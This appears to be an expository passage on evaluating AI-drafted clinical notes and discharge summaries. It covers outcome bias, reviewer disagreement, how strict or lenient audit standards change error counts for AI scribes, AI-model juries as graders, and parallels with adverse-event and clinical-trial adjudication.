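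Physicians also judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anesthesia had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The 112 anesthesiologists who judged the cases did not know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary.

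Every version included an injury, so this experiment cannot show what reviewers would think if they did not know the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) also tested that condition in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*. For each of four cases, they randomly assigned 191 Dutch physicians to read about a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome.

| Case | Care rated adequate: good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
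|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Injury | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the fourth case, a headache for which the care was excellent, the outcome made no significant difference. For abdominal pain, physicians' judgments were almost the same when the outcome was withheld as when it was good, so the bias came mainly from learning of a bad outcome. For chest pain, where the care was poor, the bias came mainly from learning of a good one, which tripled the share of physicians who considered the care adequate. The physicians' years of experience made no difference, so a hospital cannot avoid the problem by choosing senior reviewers.

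The chest pain result is particularly relevant to drafts because most patients do reasonably well after leaving the hospital, even if the summary has a gap. Reviewers who know that a patient did well may judge the gap more leniently, and a review of outcomes would make many risky drafts look safe. Reviewers who look only at cases that went badly would have the opposite bias.

AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by the US government, recommends hiding the outcome from people who classify diagnostic mistakes. This seems right for drafts too, and researchers can do it easily by giving reviewers only the notes from before discharge. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues did so in effect, and all their patients had left the hospital alive. Their reviewers still knew how the stay had gone, but a discharge summary is supposed to be written with that knowledge. Hiding the author's identity does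 not prevent outcome bias, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a model wrote the text may still judge it harshly if the patient died.

Even when the outcome is hidden, a reviewer has to imagine one to score harm. A hospitalist who recently treated a patient with a missed cancer may imagine the worst about every nodule the text omits, and blinding cannot remove the influence of that experience.

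The other problem is that reviewers disagree even when they all know the same outcome. In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the physicians who read the records judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but would probably or definitely have prevented only 6%. The reviewers disagreed about individual deaths.

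Disagreement between reviewers matters most when the event is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 drafts are dangerous, and that a reviewer recognizes nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. She reports about 59 dangerous drafts, nearly six times the true number. If a draft counts only when a second, equally good reviewer independently flags it, the total falls to about 11. It would fall less if the two reviewers shared the same mistaken ideas about what is dangerous, and requiring two flags also misses more of the dangerous drafts. Still, the drop in false alarms is a good reason to have two people score harm, which the emergency department study did not do.

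### Unedited drafts from older models

The San Francisco study compared unedited AI narratives with narratives that physicians had presumably reread and corrected before signing. Editing the AI narratives might have closed the gap in omissions, or it might still have left more false statements than in the physicians' text, as the NYU experiment suggests. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that AI narratives may be a viable option after human review, but they did not test that review. The Veterans Health Administration study has the same limitation. Taylor Anderson, an informatics physician who was not one of its authors, told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on the edited note that enters the chart.

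No patient's care depended on these drafts. A finding missing from the narrative may still be in the summary's list of test results. The next doctor may call the hospital or may never read the summary. Reviewers can consider these possibilities when they score potential harm, but the notes from the stay contain no information about them.

The models are also old. The emergency department study used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023, and the analysis in the discharge study dates from July 2024. Hospitals now have much newer models, so the published error rates are a poor estimate of a current tool's error rates. Some kinds of error may have fallen more than others. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share of emergency summaries with an inaccuracy fell from 36% to 10%, but the share with an omission fell only from 50% to 47%.

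The physicians' rate of 1.82 errors per narrative should go out of date more slowly and could serve as a benchmark for newer models. A hospital could rerun the San Francisco protocol on the same 100 stays with its current model. Producing the new drafts would take minutes, but two hospitalists would again have to read every chart.

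## How the review standard changes the error count

A review standard is the rule for what reviewers count as an error. Two reviewers who notice the same discrepancy in a chart can report different numbers of errors if only one of them thinks it worth recording. Researchers rarely measure how much the standard affects their results. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues measured this in their audit of AI scribes by having the same model judge the same suspected errors under two different standards.

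### An audit of three AI scribes

The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which it does not name. In 57, British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Simulated American outpatient visits made up 45, and the team wrote the other 40. One scribe wrote two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes in all.

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, reviewed every note 12 times. In each of the first 11 passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they could justify doing so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

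This panel upheld 618 candidates. They came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Because several passes could find the same error, the team estimates that the 618 candidates represent about 265 distinct errors. In one error, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Some notes of telephone calls recorded a physical examination.

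The set-up probably caused some of the errors. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and when a name was inaudible they sometimes made one up. If invented identities and calendar dates are excluded, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

The authors build commercial evaluation tools at Composo, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need checking. They used none of their commercial products in the audit and published their prompts and findings. They did not publish the scribes' notes, which limits how far outsiders can check the results.

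### What two clinicians made of the findings

A physician on the team, who had also designed the audit, judged 30 candidates without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. The physician considered 20 of the 21 upheld findings genuine (95.2%, confidence interval 77.3% to 99.2%). A clinician from outside the team judged 12 other upheld findings and considered all of them genuine. The panel therefore seems to have upheld few false findings.

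However, the physician also judged all nine refused candidates in the set to be genuine failures, and the outside clinician judged four more refused candidates to be genuine. These 13 came from 1,697 candidates that the panel had rated highly important but refused. Thirteen is a small sample, but if even half of the 1,697 are genuine, the panel refused more genuine findings than it upheld.

Between them, the two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 suspected errors. Nearly all of them may have been real, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error and the evidence for it. Including some deliberately false examples would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

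The wording of the question may matter too, because a physician can consistently believe that a note has a genuine fault and that a study was right not to count it. In another session, the same physician was asked whether each of ten omissions the panel had rejected was one "the study should have counted." The physician said no to eight and abstained on two. However, these were different candidates, and most came with only part of the note.

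### The same candidates under two instructions

To measure the effect of the standard, the team had Claude rejudge the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes. Only the instruction changed, while the evidence and settings stayed the same.

Under the strict instruction from the main audit, the model had to refute a candidate error "if at all defensible" and whenever it was uncertain. Acceptable grounds included paraphrase, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to judge like an informal reviewer about to sign the note and uphold any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one.

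| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld (of 1,295) | Notes with at least one failure (of 115) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) |
| Full panel, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) |

With the lenient instruction, Claude upheld 8.5 times as many candidates, including every one it had upheld before. The share of the same notes in which it found a failure rose from 28% to 97%. The choice of model had a smaller effect, but GPT-5.5 found failures in about twice as many notes as Claude under identical instructions. Two reviewers with the same written rule may therefore apply it quite differently.

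Fox and colleagues say that neither 28% nor 97% is the true rate, because they had no independent way to decide which standard is right. The 97% figure does not mean that nearly every note is dangerous, since the lenient instruction allows trivial faults to count. The 28% figure leaves out failures that both clinicians considered genuine. Both figures leave out any error that the model never proposed or dismissed early as unimportant.

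The review standard also affected the comparison between scribes. The panel upheld 4.5 times as large a share of candidate errors for the worst scribe as for the best under the strict rule, but only 1.2 times as large a share under the lenient rule. The two worse scribes swapped ranks between the rules, so a hospital choosing between them could reach opposite conclusions from the same notes, depending on which rule it used.

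One vendor's research team saw a similar effect. In its study, cited by Fox and colleagues, the share of flagged material fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the team accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

### One finding, two verdicts

In one of the audited consultations, the clinician speculated about the patient's medicines and the patient gave an ambiguous "yes." Two scribes recorded this as a confirmed list of current medication. The panel unanimously refused to count either case as an error, but the outside clinician graded both as critical failures.

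Suppose something similar happens when Mrs. Hale first sees the doctor in her daughter's city. The doctor guesses aloud that she takes 5 mg of amlodipine. She says, "Yes, I think that's the one," and the scribe writes "amlodipine 5 mg daily" under current medications.

A reviewer with the strict instruction asks whether anyone could defend the entry. Mrs. Hale agreed with the doctor, and doctors often record medicines based on what the patient says, so the reviewer refutes the candidate. A reviewer with the lenient instruction asks whether the doctor would want to change the entry before signing. The doctor probably would, because the next reader will assume that someone checked the dose, so this reviewer upholds the candidate.

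Both reviewers understood the transcript, and both may believe that 5 mg is the right dose. They disagree about whether a note should be allowed to present a guess as a fact. If the note has no other fault, it counts as clean in one audit and as faulty in the other.

### Which errors a strict standard leaves out

A strict standard lowers the count of some kinds of error more than others. In the full audit, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidates about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those about fabricated content, but only 6.1% of omissions. A reviewer can settle whether a dose is wrong by checking the transcript. Whether a note needed a particular fact is usually debatable, and the models were instructed to refute anything debatable.

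The effect of the review standard is clearest for text placed under the wrong heading. In the 115 notes, the panel upheld 4.3% of these candidate errors, and the lenient review upheld 88.5%. Most reviewers would move a misplaced sentence if they noticed it, but it is easy to argue that the information is still in the note.

The same argument removes some omissions from the error count. When GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 omissions that the panel had rejected, it attributed ten of the rejections to the missing fact appearing elsewhere in the note. Suppose Mrs. Hale's discharge summary mentions ibuprofen in the hospital course but not in the list of medicines to stop. Under a standard that accepts a mention anywhere in the note, this is not an omission, but a pharmacist who reads only the list will not know that she should stop taking it.

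This helps explain why omissions make up only 23.1% of the new audit's findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers. Real differences between products also matter. In one of the earlier audits, the same reviewers found that omissions were 54% of one scribe's errors and 83% of another's. But the low share in the new audit is poor evidence that its scribes left out less information.

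### How far physicians agree

Human reviewers also differ in what they count. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers check whether 100 facts are present in drafts from a tool that often leaves facts out, and then do the same for a tool that rarely does.

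| | Tool with many omissions | Tool with few omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers say "present" | 63 | 83 |
| Only reviewer A says "present" | 7 | 7 |
| Only reviewer B says "present" | 7 | 7 |
| Both say "missing" | 23 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.22 |

For the tool with many omissions, each reviewer says "present" for 70% of the facts. By chance, they would both say "present" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and "missing" for 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58%. For the tool with few omissions, two reviewers who hardly read the drafts could agree on 82% by chance if each said "present" for 90% of the facts.

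The reviewers agree on 86 facts in both columns, but they are much less reliable at identifying omissions in the right-hand column. There, 17 facts are reported missing by at least one reviewer, and only three by both. This happened in practice with the audit's own panel, where Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on 86.2% of the 5,898 candidates but had a kappa of only 0.44 because both rejected most of them.

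MedFactEval, in which physicians choose three key facts per patient, gives reviewers an unusually simple task. Grolleau and colleagues tested it on 30 Stanford patients, with 90 key facts in total. Two versions of the MedAgentBrief tool, one using GPT-4o and the other DeepSeek-R1, each wrote a summary for every patient. Seven senior physicians then checked whether each summary contained the patient's three key facts.

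For the GPT-4o summaries, the average kappa between one physician and the majority of the other six was 67% (95% confidence interval 49% to 83%). The team writes kappa as a percentage, so this is the same value as the 0.67 in the table, not the share of facts on which the physicians agreed.

Even a yes-or-no question about a single fact leaves room for judgment. One published key fact is that a patient went home with anemia (hemoglobin of 9) and on medication to prevent blood clots. If a summary mentions the anemia and the medication but not the hemoglobin value, physicians may disagree about whether the fact is present.

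Agreement can be much lower when reviewers judge whole sections of a summary. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians rated the same 30 summaries of discharge letters, answering 33 questions about each summary's content and 61 about its layout. Across all the questions, the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, with a range of 0.07 to 0.56. A version of kappa for the whole group was only 0.20 on whether information was missing.

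Part of the reason is the arithmetic in the table, because most answers were favorable. The clinicians also interpreted the task differently from one another. The model had instructions to "show temporary medication," and the clinicians disagreed about what that covered. In another case, a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not among the discharge medicines, and the model described it as "unchanged." Only some clinicians called this a hallucination.

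A list of facts chosen in advance probably makes it easier for reviewers to agree, but it also limits what they can find. In the preprint by Grolleau and colleagues, 46 of the 90 key facts in MedFactEval concerned diagnoses and 36 concerned changes in treatment. Only five were follow-up actions, although a clear plan is among the things outpatient physicians most want from a discharge summary. A tool that omitted all five but included every other fact would still score about 94%.

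### Agreement about harm

Reviewers who agree that a fact is missing may still disagree about how much it matters. In the companion paper to their audit, Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.18. With a written guide, two models reached 0.66. The second test used different models and mostly different details, so the guide may not account for the whole improvement.

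The guide grades an error as critical if it could plausibly change a patient's care or safety, supporting if it only makes the record worse, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. The two clinicians who checked the scribe audit used the same guide. The physician on the team agreed with the existing grade on 16 of 20 findings and graded the other four higher. The outside clinician agreed on 9 of 12 and graded the other three lower.

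Together they matched 25 of 32 grades (78%), but a clinician who marked everything critical would have done about as well, because 77% of all the graded findings in the audit were critical. The clinicians graded different findings, so these results don't show how closely two physicians agree with each other about harm. One leaned toward higher grades and the other toward lower ones, which is at least a reason not to rely on a single rater.

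### AI models as adjudicators

Having several physicians review every draft is too slow for routine use. In the scribe audit, calls to the model cost about $530 in total, less than a dollar per note. A model can also apply the same written instruction to every note, and researchers can publish that instruction for others to criticize.

Grolleau and colleagues tested a jury of ten models that decided by majority vote whether each key fact was present. On the GPT-4o summaries, the jury reached a kappa of 81% with the seven physicians, compared with 67% for a single physician. The estimated difference was 15 points (confidence interval −1 to 29), so the jury may be better than one physician, but the study does not establish that. On the DeepSeek summaries, the jury reached 75%, an advantage of only 2 points. The lower end of that confidence interval was −11, slightly beyond the 10-point deficit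 that the team had decided to tolerate.

These results show that models can look for a fact once a physician has named it, but the jury did not have to decide which facts mattered. The jury also checked for statements that contradicted a key fact, and in one case it flagged a summary that described a patient switching blood thinners as starting treatment for the first time. But the comparison with the seven physicians covered only whether facts were present.

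VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues, splits a draft into single statements, searches the patient's record for relevant passages and checks whether they support each statement. According to Fox and colleagues, its best version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in machine-written hospital courses (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%).

That is a raw percentage with no correction for chance, so a checker that approved everything would also score well if most of the statements were correct. The error rate also depends on how many statements a model splits the text into. Grolleau and colleagues cite research in which one model extracted up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as another. One wrong dose in a paragraph is a 10% error rate if the model finds ten statements, and about 4% if it finds 26.

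Grolleau and colleagues also point out that the record itself may be outdated. VeriFact would probably approve the 10 mg of amlodipine in Mrs. Hale's draft, because five notes in her chart repeat that dose. It would also miss the draft's omission of her lung nodule, because it checks only the statements the draft contains.

Telling a model to look for omissions does not solve the problem. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues first asked an AI judge only whether each note was faithful to the transcript. It flagged about 10% of the notes with a planted omission and almost as many of the complete ones. When they also asked whether anything important was missing, it flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The judge had mostly become more likely to flag any note, so a hospital that saw only the number of flags might wrongly conclude that the judge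 had become much better at finding omissions.

Checking the note against a list of facts from the transcript helps more. The less sensitive of the two such methods flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and only 2.7% of the complete ones, and it identified the missing fact. In ten cases where it disagreed with an ordinary AI judge, a physician on the team agreed with the method every time. It still missed three-quarters of the notes with omissions, and it did poorly when the missing fact was repeated elsewhere in the note. The cutoffs that worked on these test notes failed on notes from the commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own.

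### The unstated standard of a treating clinician

Treating clinicians who report errors in a draft also apply a review standard, but it is usually unwritten. The Davis physicians, for example, judged omissions by what they would have written themselves. Some clinicians may report everything they would correct, as reviewers must under the lenient instruction, while others may report only errors that could hurt someone.

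Suppose a hospital gives the same AI scribe to two clinics. Physicians at the first report every fault they would fix before signing a note, while those at the second report only faults nobody could defend. If the two groups differed as much as Claude did under its two instructions, the first clinic would report problems in 97% of its notes and the second in 28%. The hospital might wrongly conclude that the scribe performs poorly on the first clinic's patients.

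Disagreement among treating clinicians is also hard to measure, because a draft written during care usually has only one treating clinician, whereas two retrospective reviewers can judge the same draft. A hospital could ask all its physicians to rate the same ten old drafts and compare how many errors each one reports. This would show differences in their standards, but not what each physician adds by knowing their own patients.

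A difference in review standards may partly explain why two Stanford evaluations found different levels of omission. The jury found that the GPT-4o version of MedAgentBrief included 65% of the key facts, omitting about one of the three per patient. In the later pilot, treating physicians reported omissions in only 25 of 100 drafts. The patients were different, and the tool may have improved. But the jury also worked from a list that physicians had made in advance, while the treating physicians had to notice what was missing and could ignore gaps they thought unimportant.

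### Two similar omission rates

At Davis, physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes they rated. The scribe audit found a verified omission in 15.4% of its notes (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 19.0%). Both figures are shares of notes, so Fox and colleagues can reasonably compare them. But their similarity alone does not show that busy physicians and a panel of AI models find about the same number of omissions, or that both figures are roughly right.

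The Davis physicians rated notes of their own visits with real patients in 2024, while the panel judged notes that scribes wrote from simulated consultations in 2026. The standards differed, and the scribes may have too. If 20% of the Davis notes had an important omission and the physicians reported 90% of these, they would report omissions in 18% of notes. If half of the audit's notes had one and the panel upheld 31% of those, it would find omissions in 15.5% of notes. The two rates would be similar even though the panel missed a much larger share of the notes with omissions.

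The match also depends on which instruction the audit used. In the 115 notes that Claude judged twice, the panel had upheld about 32 omissions, and the lenient review upheld about 288. By the lenient standard, the audit's rate would almost certainly have been far above 18% for the same notes. Fox and colleagues accept that the similarity validates neither method. To find out whether treating physicians and an outside panel detect the same omissions, researchers would have to give both the same notes and compare the findings one by one.

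## Studies that put both kinds of review to the same cases

No published study appears to have had treating clinicians and independent reviewers each list the errors in the same AI drafts. At Stanford, independent investigators re-examined one draft out of 100. A Danish team came closer, but its physicians scored the quality of finished notes and did not record errors in drafts.

Two older fields offer better comparisons. Patient-safety researchers have compared the injuries that treating physicians report with those that reviewers later find in the records. In many clinical trials, a local doctor and an outside committee both judge whether a patient had a stroke or another event.

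### Danish family doctors and two outside readers

In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, Olsen, Harbig and colleagues (2026) studied 20 general practitioners (GPs) in October and November 2025. Each GP documented up to 12 visits in the usual way, spent two weeks getting used to an AI scribe called Noteless, and then documented up to 12 more visits with it. Right after each visit, the GP scored the note from 1 to 5 for overall quality, structure and clarity (whether another health professional could follow the patient's course from it).

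Two physicians from outside the project, a GP and a hospital rheumatologist, later scored the same 475 notes on the same scales. They read the notes in random order and did not know which ones the scribe had drafted.

| Average score without the scribe → with it | Quality | Structure | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs, rating their own notes | 4.02 → 4.05 | 3.99 → 4.45 | 4.10 → 4.42 |
| Outside reviewer 1 | 4.00 → 4.63 | 4.00 → 4.66 | 4.26 → 4.75 |
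| Outside reviewer 2 | 4.58 → 4.44 | 4.60 → 4.52 | 4.58 → 4.70 |

The GPs saw almost no change in overall quality, while the reviewers' average score rose by 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.37). These results are compatible, because the confidence interval for the GPs' change runs from −0.33 to 0.37. But the reviewers' average combines opposing views, since one reviewer thought the notes had become much better and the other thought they had become slightly worse.

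The intraclass correlation between the two reviewers was only 0.19 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because most scores were close to 5, and the correlation tends to be low when scores vary little. Olsen and colleagues also suggest that a hospital doctor wants a complete note, while a GP wants a short one.

The team compared average scores and did not measure how often a GP and a reviewer agreed about the same note. The averages could have matched even if the GPs had disliked one half of the notes and the reviewers the other half.

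The reviewers also had only the finished note. They could not open the patient's record, and the scribe's audio no longer existed. A well-organized note with an invented symptom could therefore have received a 5 from both reviewers. This may be one reason the reviewers' combined averages were higher than the GPs', since the GPs knew what the patient had said. The GPs may also have been stricter about their own work.

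With the scribe, the GPs' average ratings of their own notes varied more from one GP to the next (the standard deviation for quality rose from 0.44 to 0.59), while the reviewers' ratings of different GPs' notes became more alike (it fell from 0.40 to 0.20). The scribe may have made everyone's notes look similar to the reviewers, while the GPs disagreed about whether it had written the note they wanted. A hospital that asked only outside reviewers would miss that disagreement.

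### How much two outside reviewers differ

If a treating physician and a later reviewer disagree on a third of the drafts they both read, this could mean that knowing the patient makes a large difference. But if two reviewers who never met the patient disagree just as often, the question is probably hard to answer consistently.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends measuring how much clinicians disagree with each other before comparing an AI judge with them, by having several clinicians independently apply the same criteria to the same cases. The paper cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. They had the same guidelines and transcripts, but their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the standard.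 Comparisons of treating clinicians with later reviewers also need this measure of disagreement.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) gives an idea of how low baseline agreement between physicians can be. The study tested AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians, at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. Outside physicians later rated visits with and without the tool. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error had a kappa of 0.260. When they scored the quality of the history, two physicians came within one point of each other 77.8% of the time.

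This study did not directly compare treating clinicians with outside reviewers on AI drafts. The physicians looked for errors in patients' care, such as a wrong treatment, not in AI-generated summaries. The kappa measures how well outside physicians agreed with one another, not with the clinician who saw the patient. But if a treating clinician and an outside physician had reached a kappa of 0.25 on the same question, there would be no reason to attribute their disagreement to the clinician's knowledge of the patient.

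Only some disagreements have a right answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care. If two people disagree about that, one of them is wrong, and a third person can find out which. But two clinicians who disagree about whether a note is complete enough may both have good reasons, and the paper recommends keeping their disagreement as information. In the Stanford antibiotic case, the omission of the nine-day course was a matter of fact, but how likely it was to cause harm was a matter of judgment.

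### Injuries that physicians reported and reviewers found

Hospitals compared the two kinds of review long before AI drafts existed, but they did so to find adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care. *Physician reporting compared with medical-record review to identify adverse medical events* (1993) covers all 3,146 admissions to the medical service of a city teaching hospital over four months. The physicians in training who treated these patients reported adverse events by email. Separately, reviewers screened the records, and physicians read those that suggested a possible adverse event.

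The treating physicians reported 89 adverse events and the record review found 85, but only 41 patients appeared in both. If each patient had one event, 48 events appeared only in the physicians' reports and 44 only in the record review. The similar totals therefore don't mean that a hospital would get the same result from either method.

A larger share of the events the physicians reported were preventable (62.5%, compared with 32% for record review). These percentages probably describe the events that only one method found, because 30 of 48 is exactly 62.5% and 14 of 44 is 32%. A physician on the ward may know that a patient bled because nobody checked a blood test. The bleeding will be in the record, but clinicians are often reluctant to write down their own mistakes, so a later reviewer may see no sign that it was preventable.

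The physicians' reports cost about $15,000 and the record review about $54,000. The physicians' reports also captured a much larger share of harmful events than ordinary incident reports, which have captured 1% to 14% in other studies.

Researchers in southwestern France found a similar pattern among 778 patients in seven hospitals. They looked for adverse events by collecting data during the stay, reviewing the records afterwards, and surveying each ward on a single day. Among medical and surgical patients, data collection during the stay and record review found about the same share of the patients with an adverse event (70% and 66%), but data collection during the stay found more of the patients with a preventable event (64% and 40%). The one-day survey produced many false alarms and found none of the most serious events.

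The French study counted a case only if ward staff had confirmed it, so it excluded any injury the staff did not recognize. This may have favored the method that involved working most closely with the ward. If outside experts had made the final decision, record review might have scored better. Studies of drafts would face the same problem, because whoever settles disputed errors also determines which kind of reviewer appears more accurate.

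A third study compared ways of finding injuries from drugs on nine units of one hospital over eight months. A computer program flagged signs such as an order for an antidote, and a reviewer checked each alert. Other reviewers read the charts, and the researchers prompted nurses and pharmacists to report injuries.

| Method | Drug injuries found (of 617) | Hours of work per week |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 398 | 55 |
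| Computer program | 275 | 11 |
| Prompted reports | 23 | 5 |

Chart review and the program together found 597 injuries, only 76 of which were found by both. Nurses and pharmacists reported 23 injuries, and the other two methods had missed 20 of them, which brought the total to 617. The reports were nearly useless for estimating how often drugs injured patients, but almost all of them described injuries the hospital would otherwise not have known about. Clinicians' comments on AI drafts could be valuable in the same way, even if they capture only a small share of the errors.

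### When an outside judge changes the result

A large clinical trial may involve hundreds of local doctors, each deciding, for example, whether a patient has had a stroke. Many trials send these cases to a central committee of experts who do not know which treatment the patient received. The committee costs money and often depends on material the local doctor selected, so researchers have checked whether its review makes any difference.

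Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review, combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients in which local assessors and a committee had judged the same outcome. For each trial, it calculated one odds ratio for the treatment's effect from the local assessors' judgments and another from the committee's, then divided the first by the second. The result is 1 if the treatment looked equally good to both, and less than 1 if it looked better to the local assessors. The average was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

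Independent judges may still be needed, because in 35 of the 47 trials the local assessors did not know the treatment either and so had no obvious reason to favor it. The other 12 trials are more relevant to AI drafts, because a treating clinician normally knows that a machine wrote the text.

| Local assessors | How cases reached the committee | Trials | Local effect divided by committee's |
|---|---|---|---|
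| Did not know the treatment | Various ways | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew the treatment | Local assessors identified them | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| Knew the treatment | Independently of the local assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |

None of the three results differs clearly from 1, and the last comes from only two trials. But the differences between the groups were statistically significant (P = 0.03), plausibly because a committee that sees only the strokes local doctors report can reject a false one but can't add one they missed. The investigators who re-examined one Stanford draft were in the same position.

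*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which someone who knew the treatment and someone who did not assessed outcomes separately. It excludes committees that reviewed local doctors' decisions, because such committees often know the first verdict or see only reported events. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

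Assessors who knew which treatment patients had received judged it more favorably than assessors who did not. The ratio of the first group's odds ratios to the second's was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the first group's odds ratios exaggerated the benefit by an average of 36%. Yet in the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two groups typically agreed on 78% of patients. In a typical trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

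Errors in so few patients could matter because they favored the new treatment. Compared with the blinded assessors, those who knew the treatment recorded 18% fewer failures among control patients and 35% fewer among patients who received the new treatment.

How unevenly errors fall matters more than how many there are. Suppose 20 of 100 AI drafts and 20 of 100 physician drafts contain a serious fault.

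| Reviewer | AI texts reported as faulty | Physician texts reported as faulty | Texts misjudged (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Misses a quarter of faults in both kinds | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Trusts the AI and misses half of its faults | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The two fallible reviewers each judge 95% of the texts correctly. The careless reviewer still correctly concludes that AI and physician texts are equally safe, while the reviewer who trusts the AI concludes that AI texts are twice as safe. A high rate of agreement with an independent reviewer would not distinguish the two reviewers.

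Later research points to a smaller effect in the same direction as Hróbjartsson's result. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three analyses covering 83 trials that had both kinds of assessment, and the ratio was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). The bias may depend on how much judgment an outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports no average effect from unblinded assessors in four analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes (1.01, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). However, these analyses compared different trials, which makes a bias harder to isolate.

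Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, found no stroke trial whose result would have changed without an adjudication committee. They then simulated how many wrong verdicts it would take to change a result. Misjudging about 2% to 6% of patients was enough if the errors favored one treatment. If the errors were random, a simulated trial with 5,000 patients could keep the same result with more than 60% of its events misjudged.

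In the real trials, local doctors and committees agreed on 88% to 92% of verdicts about the cause of a death or whether a bleed was major, but on only 54% of verdicts about how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event. Rating the potential harm of a draft is more like the second task, because the reviewer must judge what a sentence might cause someone to do. A hospital that can afford independent review of only some judgments should therefore probably start with the harm ratings. Committees cost an average of about £2,300 for each verdict they corrected.

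The trials are reassuring only about comparisons. If local doctors miss a quarter of strokes in both treatment groups, the treatment's measured relative effect may hardly change. Likewise, clinicians who compare two AI scribes without knowing which is which may rank them correctly even if they overlook many errors. The Penda results are consistent with this, since physicians who often disagreed about individual visits still found 12.7% fewer treatment errors with the AI adviser. The reduction was about 20% when two AI models graded the visits, so the estimated size of the effect depended on the grader.

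But hospitals also want to know how many drafts are dangerous, and missed errors do not cancel out in that count. The careless reviewer in the example correctly judged the two kinds of text equally safe but reported 15 faults when there were 20. In most draft pilots, clinicians rate one tool, know that it is AI and have no other text to compare it with. An independent check is more valuable in these pilots than in a typical blinded trial.

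### How an injury differs from an error in a text

An injury can leave several traces, such as an abnormal blood test, an order for an antidote or an unplanned operation, so two methods can find the same injury from different traces. An error in a draft exists only in the text, and a reviewer finds it by comparing the text with a source.

Later review is therefore better suited to wrong statements in drafts than to injuries. Even a year later, anyone with the draft and the chart can see that one has 4 days and the other 14. Reviewers of an injury have to decide whether medical care caused it, which may remain uncertain even with a complete record.

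The advantage disappears if the hospital keeps only the signed summary, because the record then omits errors that were corrected, even though it still shows bleeding that was treated.

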